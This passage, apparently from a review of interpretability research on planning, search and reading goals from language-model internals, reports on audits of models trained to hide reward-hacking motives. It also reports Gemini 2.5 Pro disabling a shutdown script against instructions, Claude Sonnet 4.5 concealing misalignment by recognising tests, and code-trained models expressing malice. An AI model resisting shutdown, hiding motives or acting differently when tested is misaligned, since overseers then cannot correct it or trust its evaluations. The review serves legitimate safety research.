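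The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both the correct next part of a formula and an incorrect alternative, and it followed the incorrect one. When the researchers suppressed the incorrect option, the model wrote the right formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan.

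But these criteria can give false positives. The formula was for tetrahedral numbers, the numbers of balls in triangular pyramids, and includes the term (*n* + 2). The method traced the plan for this "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. A language model's activations at a given word can depend only on that word and the ones before it, and the instructions specified what to find only after the word "find". So the feature wasn't planning this formula at that point. Suppressing it may have disturbed something more general.

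### One planner or many?

The evidence so far suggests that language models don't use the same planning process for rhymes, articles and code. If they did, researchers could study that process in a simple task and look for its goal input. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and for couplets. They think models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with those that are common or matter most to the training score. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma-2 9B carry most of the information about a planned rhyme but contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question.

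The mechanisms are similar in that features for a later word activate other features, which determine the words that lead up to it. But to retarget these models, people would have to find and edit a different mechanism for each kind of plan. Larger models might develop a more unified planner, but none of these studies has found one.

### Search in written steps

A model that writes out its reasoning can spread a search over thousands of forward passes, so the search isn't limited to what the fixed number of layers in one pass can compute. It can propose an answer, check it, and go back if the check fails. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes this as moving through a series of states, where backtracking means returning to an earlier one. Going back matters because errors accumulate. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a 20-step chain with no way to correct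 mistakes has only a 36 per cent chance of being right throughout.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences and devoted more of them to backtracking, expressing uncertainty and trying examples. Adding a direction in activation space increased backtracking, and subtracting it reduced backtracking.

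The decision to backtrack seems to begin before the model writes "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculated a steering direction from activations 8 to 13 tokens before that word, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Adding this direction made a reasoning model backtrack much more often, although it didn't directly promote the word "wait". They could also calculate the direction from the base model, the version before reasoning training, but adding it to that model did not cause backtracking. The reasoning training must therefore have given an existing representation a new use. The direction is only one part of the mechanism, since the model sometimes backtracks without it and sometimes carries on when it is present.

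In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) searched 32,768 features for those that most affect the probability of "wait". On a problem about prime numbers, strengthening one feature led the model to conclude that it had found the only solution, and reversing it led the model to look for another. Other features made it start over or repeat "I don't know" in a loop. Most of these demonstrations used a single problem. In a test on 100 maths problems, strengthening any of four chosen features made the answers longer, and one of them cut accuracy from 81 to 61 per cent.

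Much of what looks like search in these texts may be repetition. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models with 32 billion weights. In about 87 per cent of responses, the model never proposed more than one answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average, depending on the model. It could still have been comparing different methods or rejecting intermediate steps between proposals. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "wait" that reopens the problem from one that rechecks a settled answer. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found less backtracking in correct responses than in incorrect ones, perhaps because models backtrack most when they are already having difficulty.

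Cheng and colleagues also studied what makes a model stop. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, and calculated the direction in activation space that separates high ratings from low ones. Adding this direction after a proposal made the model stop sooner, cutting about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens. Subtracting it added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case. Adding the direction from the start of the response was riskier, and lowered one model's score on a hard maths competition from 80.8 to 75.8 per cent. The researchers caution that the models may normally use this direction less strongly than they did under steering.

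A model can also switch answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons through a series of hidden steps and produces no text until the end, so reading its text would not help anyone follow its search. On 32 per cent of questions, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. In 72 per cent of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option whose wording was closest to the question, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. This suggests that the model was rejecting superficial matches.

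### What would people retarget?

When a model searches in writing, people can read its candidate plans in the text, but the model generates and judges those plans inside its forward passes. The directions for backtracking and confidence affect when it abandons a plan and when it stops, but they don't specify the plan's goal. If researchers lower a model's confidence, it will check its answer again by the same standard.

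Training may mainly affect these decisions about when to do what. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from base models. The base model wrote the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have written something different, they used the reasoning model's activations to select one of 5 to 15 behaviours, such as checking a result, and a steering vector to make the base model do it. This recovered about 76 per cent of the improvement over the base model for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent for those trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The reasoning model still had to run alongside the base model to choose each behaviour, so the experiment separates the choice from the behaviours but doesn't explain how the model makes that choice. If reasoning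 models have a goal that people could edit, it probably influences the choice.

Part of the goal is also in the text, which contains the user's request and often the model's restatement of it. Anyone can change these words, and every later forward pass will read the new version. This is ordinary prompting, and it works well when the model is trying to follow the text. It wouldn't be enough for Wentworth's assistant that aims for high ratings, because the forward passes that judge its drafts would keep aiming for high ratings whatever the text said. People would have to find that goal in the activations and change it in every pass where the model proposes, checks or decides to stop. A single edit to the weights might be enough, since the same weights run at every token, but only if the model uses the same representation of its goal for all three.

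A model may choose its answer before it writes out the reasoning steps. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. They regard this as latent planning, because the model must have represented the answer before it wrote the steps. The answer then has the same role as "rabbit" in the couplet, and the reasoning is the line that leads up to it. Correcting the reasoning without finding the planned answer might just produce a different justification for the same answer.

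## Can the goals of a language-model agent be read from its internals?

The planned rhyme "rabbit" was a target that lasted for one line of verse. An agent that books travel or repairs software pursues a target over thousands of forward passes, and people would like to know what it is before they rely on the agent. But a language model can have a goal in three senses, and a method that finds goals in one sense may miss those in the others.

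The *task* is what the prompt asks for, such as the cheapest flight to Lisbon. A *learned preference* is a tendency stored in the weights during training that affects choices across many tasks, such as favouring answers that users will rate highly. The *aims of a character* belong to whoever the model is playing. A model writing dialogue for a jealous colleague has to represent what the colleague wants, and the helpful assistant that users talk to may also be a character.

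Changing "Lisbon" to "Oslo" in the prompt retargets the agent, but it changes only the task. Suppose a shopping agent has a learned preference for one brand. It will look for whatever the user asks for, whether shoes or a kettle, but favour that brand each time. In any single transcript the agent seems to be just following instructions, and the preference shows up only as a pattern across many prompts. Telling the agent to ignore brands might remove the pattern or just make it harder to notice. Retargeting is meant to change lasting goals like this preference.

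### A goal square and a useless key

In the grid study by Arghal and colleagues, the agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. It saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and moved one square at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as moving right.

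When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In other grids, one of two equally short routes contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which competed with the prompt. If so, a learned tendency can influence an agent even when its instructions are clear.

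Researchers trained probes on the agent's activations from just before it began to reason. Given a square's coordinates, each probe classified the square as agent, goal, wall or empty. A small neural network labelled up to 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe on the same grids. Because the neural network is more flexible, it may have computed some of this information itself rather than reading it from the activations. It often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the square it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

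On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers infer that many mistakes come from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the agent has only four possible moves, so a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right. A comparison with such maps would make the figure more informative.

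After the agent wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent and the goal became harder to locate, but the agent's next move became easier to predict. A decoder that had to produce the next ten moves all at once got the first one right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using those from after it. The earlier activations were more useful for predicting longer sequences. With them, the decoder got the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Reasoning seems to turn a rough picture of the grid and the route into a decision about the next step, so an overseer who looks for the goal just before the agent acts might be looking too late.

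Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal states are consistent with goal-directedness, but they couldn't show that it uses the map they decoded. They patched in activations from prompts where the agent or the goal was on a different square. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes had found the map had no effect. The agent's moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing the activations in every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid. The study therefore supports the first of the five claims in the first section, that activations contain information about the future, but not the second, that the network uses it. Even a perfect result would only have located a goal already stated in the prompt.

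### Preferences fitted to choices

A lasting preference should show up across many choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), chosen so that the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

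Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* leads by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested. Some of their preferences were surely unintended. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

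Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict these utilities from a model's activations for each outcome. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers conclude that the models represent utility. But a model that has learned from human writing must represent how good or bad people would consider an event, and a probe could find that information whether or not the model uses it to choose. It would be stronger evidence if changing the represented value changed the model's choices to match.

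The utilities also depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn an exchange rate of ten lives for one into about four for one or 25 for one. This looks more like shard theory's situation-dependent drives than a single fixed utility function.

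In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Fitted utilities predicted the models' new choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy, but blind judges preferred the entries written for high-ranked outcomes only 51.2 per cent of the time. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

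The models could have done better, since urging them to make an effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore it completely, because their entries were worse when it promised to fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused. The utilities therefore seem to capture how a model judges outcomes when someone asks it to choose or advise, but they are much weaker evidence of what it works towards.

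### Looking for a hidden motive

When researchers read a goal from an ordinary model, they have no known answer to check it against. They therefore train models to have hidden motives and test whether auditors can find them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others introduced a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for such an auditing game. They had trained it to exploit flaws in a reward model, an automated judge that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. This single motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips.

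Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that some interpretability tools had helped auditors win the earlier game by tracing the model's habits to the training data that caused them. This method is useful when auditors have the data, but it does not read the model's motive from its activations.

The 2026 experiment withheld the training data and gave an AI auditor a new tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a short text about it. Another copy sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation *â* is close to the original *a*, so the text has to carry information about it. The researchers measure success as

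1 − E‖*a* − *â*‖² / E‖*a* − *ā*‖²,

where E is the average over many activations and *ā* is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0 and a perfect copy would score 1. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The auditor found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with these texts and in less than 3 per cent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that activations can reveal something about an objective, but the auditor still usually failed on a model that researchers had deliberately given a single motive.

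*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these were closer to goals, such as secret loyalty to a country, and others were habits, such as flattery. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if at least one was right. Using only chat, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the models, by having another AI write many openings for the model to continue as plain text.

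The tools that used activations helped with only some of the models. The investigator's average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It hardly changed for models that had learned from example conversations. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3 per cent. One of the more useful tools was an activation oracle, which Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes as a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal relevant evidence without helping, because the investigator didn't use the tool enough or couldn't separate the evidence from noise.

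Success rates are much higher when researchers know what they are looking for. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with three planted objectives, one of which was to promote an invented brand of mousse. The researchers ranked features by how much more active they were on prompts related to the objective than on ordinary ones. The feature that named the objective ranked first in all six runs, across two model families. But an auditor who already had the right prompts would know most of the answer.

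*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) calls the case without candidate answers the hardest and the most important for auditing. It suggests that people check an oracle's most confident answers first. In tests where the oracle had to find a secret word, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one at least 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Checking answers in this order would save an auditor some work, but many confident answers would still be wrong.

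### Can auditors trust the explanations?

Plain-English explanations are easy to believe because they are easy to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their explanations often get the theme of a passage right but invent details, such as a king the passage doesn't mention. Auditors can check such details against the passage, but not claims about the model's motives.

The training score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started training from implausible descriptions of what a model was thinking. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as a standard one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were still implausible. The two copies can evidently use words as a code, without their ordinary meanings.

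*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises another problem. The copy that writes the text is a full language model and can draw its own conclusions. If the activations show only that the audited model is adding chocolate to a soup, the copy might guess a motive from that alone. Researchers can check the guess if they planted the motive themselves, but nobody can check it for a model in ordinary use.

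Some explanations do describe information that affects behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation for the line break in the carrot couplet, this time in Claude Opus 4.6, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house". They converted the original and edited explanations back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half of the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The method is appealing because people could write a model's new target in words, but so far the target has been the word at the end of a line of verse.

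Knowing a model's goal should help people predict what it would do if its situation changed, but the explanations have done poorly at this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B quiz questions with misleading hints. They tested whether explanations could show which wrong answers the model would not have given without the hint. Their improvements to the method helped on most other tests but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They also cite a study in which several methods of this kind were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a changed prompt would change a model's behaviour.

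If this is also true of larger models, it is a serious limitation, because a goal that an auditor can read but can't use to predict behaviour is of little help for oversight. Purely behavioural methods also have a weakness, since a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test could hide its goals from them. Anthropic reports that explanations showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

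### The goals of a character

The goals that auditors look for may belong to a character rather than to the network as a whole. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that such a character explains much of how AI assistants behave. A language model first learns to predict text by and about people. To continue a story about a man who wants the same promotion as his friend, it has to represent what the man wants. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. On this view, the network is like an author, and the Assistant's goals matter most.

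*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by traits that persist across texts. A persona can behave differently at work and with friends, but its values must stay consistent. Under this definition, the shifting exchange rates that Trhlik and colleagues measured would mean either that writing for Reddit brings out a partly different character, or that the fitted numbers aren't the character's values.

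The best evidence for this view comes from the odd ways training generalises. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people. Insecure code has little to do with such a desire, but someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code, since the model was then just following instructions. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled the change was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

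Other work suggests that assistants reuse characters from earlier in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits within the first 0.22 per cent of one model's initial training, and these directions could still steer the finished assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps many characters in activation space. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant lies close to helpful human professionals, and the main direction that separates it from other characters already exists before assistant training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on some of the characters' traits.

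If the Assistant's goals are those of a character, they are probably made of concepts that people would recognise, which is one requirement of Wentworth's proposal. But the network may predict what such a character would do without comparing plans against those goals, so the goals might not be the input to a search. The character can also change during a conversation. Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations moved some models away from the Assistant and made them behave less like it.

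### Or an objective behind the character

The alternative is that training gives the network a persistent objective of its own, like the mesa-objective Hubinger and colleagues described. The network would then play the Assistant only as long as this served the objective. Marks and colleagues accept that training can produce goals in a network that plays no character, because networks have learned superhuman chess and Go without human examples to imitate. They think assistants are more likely to reuse the characters they already have, since that is a simpler way to fit the training data. They add that much more training on tasks, or training in settings unlike anything in human writing, could make such reuse less likely.

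They also describe an intermediate case. Suppose training rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to switch between characters until one of them holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of the characters had that goal. Wentworth's example of an assistant that aims for high ratings could work the same way, in which case an auditor who examined only the Assistant's values would miss the goal.

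Marks and colleagues tested whether a model has preferences outside the assistant character. They wrote the start of a user's message, which said that a coin toss would decide between a dice problem (heads) and a request to help poison a city's water (tails), and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish it. The model wrote that the coin landed on heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent of the time. It still favoured the harmless task when they varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails. Before assistant training, the model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

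The Assistant wasn't speaking here, so more than its dialogue must have changed. The network may have preferences of its own, but the Assistant's traits may also have spread to the other text the network writes. Marks and colleagues note, as evidence against a strong hidden objective, that finished models usually continue ordinary text much as they did before assistant training, with no sign of a consistent aim.

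A better test would have one network play many characters with conflicting aims. If its choices follow each character's aims, the character view is probably right. If its choices all lean towards whatever training rewarded, researchers could look for the activations responsible. They could then check whether those activations had the same role before assistant training, and whether the lean remains when they suppress the features for the Assistant's traits. If the role is new and the lean remains, that would be good evidence of a separate objective. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from earlier training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so finding only old features would be weaker evidence against a separate objective.

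Researchers should first try such a test on models where they know the answer. Marks and colleagues describe a suitable example. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both versions would give users the same false impression, but a probe for lying might detect only the first, because Bob really doesn't know.

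## Can research on one behaviour at a time reach goals and search?

Someone who studied only the model's denials about the Olympics couldn't tell Alice's lie from Bob's ignorance. Most work in mechanistic interpretability explains one behaviour at a time, and some researchers doubt that such explanations will ever add up to an account of a model's goals or its search process. The case for this view rests on five premises:

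1. Many different goals fit the same behaviour.
2. A capable model has too many behaviours for anyone to list.
3. An explanation that researchers find on one kind of prompt may hold only for that kind.
4. A model may plan only on hard inputs, which studies of simple behaviours leave out.
5. Important computation may bypass the parts that researchers have explained.

If all five are true, researchers could collect circuits for years without learning a model's goals. But the evidence for some is mixed, and others are equally a problem for people who look for goals directly.

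### Many goals fit one behaviour

Suppose that ten properties of an object always occur together in training, and that an agent pursues only objects with some particular combination of them. There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations, and the agent's behaviour in training fits all of them. Once researchers have thought of the ten properties, which is the hard part, they can find the right combination with ten experiments, each removing one property to see whether the agent still pursues the object.

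Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes a more worrying example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and the prompt warned that it would be shut down before it had finished them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This could be explained by a goal of staying on or just a goal of finishing the task. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. A model with a weak goal of staying on might also obey such a firm instruction, so the test doesn't exclude every other motive, but it made the harmless explanation much more likely without requiring the researchers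 to look inside the model.

Research on one behaviour at a time fails if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic's alignment tests initially found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Google DeepMind warns that side effects of the steering are hard to rule out in such experiments. But the example supports the case for looking inside models, since testing behaviour alone had led to the wrong conclusion. It doesn't show that researchers have to find the goal itself, because the vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, as Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

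Tracing a circuit may not reveal the model's goal either. The parts that use the cheese's location to choose the mouse's next move could look the same whether the mouse wanted the cheese as an end in itself or as a step towards something else.

### Too many behaviours to list

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the field's own review of its problems, accepts that no finite set of tests can capture everything a model might do. It adds, citing Colognese and Jose, that people could predict a model's behaviour in many more situations if they understood its goals, or "the internal mechanisms that determine their action plans and actions". This is the main argument for looking for goals. The review also suggests that interpretability could provide evidence for or against mesa-optimization.

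Researchers who study single behaviours can reply that they don't need to list every behaviour if the model uses the same components for many of them, because they could list the components instead. If they identified every component and found nothing related to biological weapons, they could conclude that the model probably can't help anyone build one. *Open Problems* calls this enumerative safety. It is less useful for goals, because any model trained on enough human writing will have features for flattery, and whether it aims to flatter depends on how the rest of the network uses them.

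Wentworth has made the related objection that someone can understand each of a hundred parts separately without understanding the system they form. Individual neurons and weights are already very simple, so if understanding the parts were enough, nobody would find neural networks mysterious. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further, doubting that any description of a terabyte-sized model could be short enough for a person to grasp. That is probably true of a complete description, but a description of how a network chooses its plans might be much shorter. For example, the account of how the Sokoban agent finds a route has only five steps.

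### Does an explanation hold for other prompts?

The evidence conflicts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided familiar tasks into variants, such as picking a name from three people instead of two. For each variant, the researchers found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit also reproduced the model's behaviour on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. A one-way result doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses two unrelated mechanisms, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs plus extra parts.

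*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studied how GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject and found different circuits for different sentence templates. Since people can write endless templates, it concluded that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal".

But two circuits can look different and still do the same job. Researchers often measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections both contain by the number that appear in either. In the study of task variants, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. If each circuit had 100 connections, the pairs would share about 70 and 62 connections, respectively. Overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether one circuit can replace another.

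*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) directly measured how well one circuit could replace another. Circuits found on prompts with words of different frequencies transferred well, with efficiencies between 0.81 and 0.99. To check that the test could detect a real difference, the researchers used six models that had learned either to copy the answer from the prompt or to recall it from a memorised table, depending on a single token at the start of the prompt. Circuits transferred less well between copying and recall, and their overlap was 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits found on different samples where the model answered the same way.

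*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also found a circuit that generalises. The study tested its subject–verb agreement circuit on new subjects and verbs, other templates, and altered sentences. On a measure of how well the circuit alone controls the verb, it scored 83 per cent for the original template and between 81 and 88 per cent for most alterations. The main exception was adding an adverb just before the verb.

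Some explanations hold for other prompts and some don't, and researchers can test which do. The bigger problem for goals may be that, as *Open Problems* points out, a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task and still be a bad approximation of the model on individual examples. An average is often good enough for studying grammar, but an overseer who wants to know whether a model will pursue a harmful goal may care most about one rare example.

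### Does planning appear only on hard inputs?

Researchers usually choose behaviours that are easy to define and trace. *Open Problems* calls this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. For example, GPT-2 doesn't need a plan to pick the right name, so even a perfect explanation of that task would reveal nothing about planning.

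The chess research suggests that this is mostly a problem with the choice of inputs. Erik Jenner and colleagues got much clearer results after they discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve. Jenner later described this as a way to study how a strong network outperforms a weak one. A dataset chosen this way is still narrow, but it selects for whatever the stronger network does better, which may include planning.

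The method needs a weaker model and a clear standard of success. Chess provides both, but the method would be harder to apply to an agent with a lasting goal. *Open Problems* notes that most interpretability work explains predictions at a single time step, while many capabilities extend over a long series of steps. Google DeepMind found that most existing techniques work poorly on agents and long chains of written reasoning. I think this limitation is a better reason to doubt current research than the simplicity of its examples. A researcher who chose harder prompts but still explained one token at a time could miss a goal that shows up only across a whole project.

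### Computation that bypasses the explained parts

Google DeepMind gives self-repair as one reason complete reverse-engineering still seems far away. In GPT-2, for example, other heads took over from the Name Mover Heads. Some heads also work against the right answer, and *Open Problems* points out that methods that look for parts that improve performance will tend to miss them. Approximating activations with a set of features always leaves some error, which could contain important computation.

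Wentworth wants a guarantee that no dangerous optimisation happens outside the structures an interpretability tool can recognise. He hopes natural abstractions will help provide one. These abstractions summarise all the information that matters at a distance, so a model should gain nothing by using other concepts. But nobody has proved this for a trained network.

People who look directly for a search process would also have to show, after finding one, that the model has no other and that no later computation overrides it. In Leela, the late layers sometimes override a correct calculation. Both approaches face this requirement, so it gives no reason to prefer looking for goals over studying behaviours.

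### Narrow tasks as a route to search

The clearest evidence of planning so far has come from the kind of narrow study that, according to the argument, can't find it. Jenner expected that finding signs of search in Leela would require a good understanding of the network, but later concluded that it didn't. Someone new to interpretability did the project in three to four months of full-time work, and established tools such as activation patching were enough. Researchers can evidently study a broad question with a narrow dataset.

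The study of the Sokoban agent needed more knowledge of the parts. Probes revealed its plan, but researchers worked out how it chooses between two routes only after labelling its channels and examining the weights that connect them. This fits the view of Chris Olah, a founder of the field. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he hoped that researchers would eventually recognise larger structures in networks, comparable to an animal's organs, but thought they first needed a solid understanding of smaller ones. However, anatomists described the heart long before anyone had seen a cell, because hearts are easy to see with the naked eye. Nobody knows yet whether a network's search process would be as easy to see.

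Jenner is still fairly enthusiastic about studying complex algorithms at this higher level, but thinks the chess results are only mildly useful for AI safety. One reason is that safety researchers care most about search with a compact goal that people could read or replace. Jenner didn't expect to find such a goal in Leela and thinks it probably doesn't have one, because a network can search for good chess moves without any internal representation of the aim of winning.

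Jenner also doubts that a vague understanding of a model's algorithms would help much by itself. It might lead researchers to the parts that matter for safety, but they could probably find many of those parts more easily with probes. It would be more valuable as half of a complete explanation, with some researchers working down from large structures and others working up from small ones until they meet, which Jenner thinks is a long way off. Jenner says the project's expected benefit for safety looked smaller after more thought, though the project had other motives, including curiosity and learning the methods.

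This seems a fair assessment of the chess work as a step towards retargeting, but the result has some value as a test of the assumption that networks learn to search. If a network trained only to choose good chess moves had shown no sign of look-ahead, there would be less reason to expect search in other networks.

### Looking for a part that may not exist

Researchers who start from a goal or a search process have to guess what it will look like. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts reverse engineering, which starts from a network's parts, with an approach that starts from a human concept and looks for the matching part. The second approach can find only concepts that researchers thought to look for, and networks don't always use those concepts. For example, one small network learned to do modular addition, the kind people use to add hours on a clock. Its method was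 based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Someone who searched the network for a procedure like carrying the one would have found nothing, or only something that resembled it.

Researchers can also be misled when they seem to find what they were looking for. In an older language model, people gave the same direction in activation space very different meanings depending on which collection of sentences they looked at. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that a part can be important for a behaviour, and contain information that a probe can read, without playing the role that researchers assign to it. The critic in CoinRun, for example, pointed to a goal that the agent wasn't pursuing. Researchers need to test a part's role by intervening on it.

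Good interventions reduce this risk but don't remove it. If a network spreads its goal across many parts, a researcher who expects a single goal input may keep finding components that behave a little like one.

### Theory first

Wentworth agrees that current methods won't produce a reliable account of a model's goals. He doesn't think people should use them to look for goals, and wants a theory of abstraction first. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he imagines someone describing a neural network as a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The tree has to be enormous, so the person concludes that the network is hopelessly complicated instead of realising that a tree was the wrong way to describe it.

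Wentworth once thought that living organisms were too messy to understand in this way. He changed his mind after reading a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon, which shows that the networks of genes that regulate one another contain many recurring patterns that people can interpret. These patterns evolved even though organisms weren't selected to be understandable, so Wentworth expects trained neural networks to have an understandable structure too.

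*The Plan − 2025 Update* argues that engineering usually works well only in fields with solid theoretical foundations, because without them there are too many possibilities to explore by trial and error. Deep learning is a counterexample, since people built today's models with little theory of how they work. The researchers who found look-ahead in Leela and path channels in the Sokoban agent didn't have a theory of abstraction either, but they knew in advance what a chess move or a route looks like. A theory would be more useful for concepts such as user intention, where nobody knows what to look for.

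### Complete understanding

Other researchers want to understand networks completely but prefer to start with experiments. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues that knowing how a model works is most valuable when its behaviour can't settle an important question, such as whether it is scheming. Gao also expects methods that people understand to be more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before they fail.

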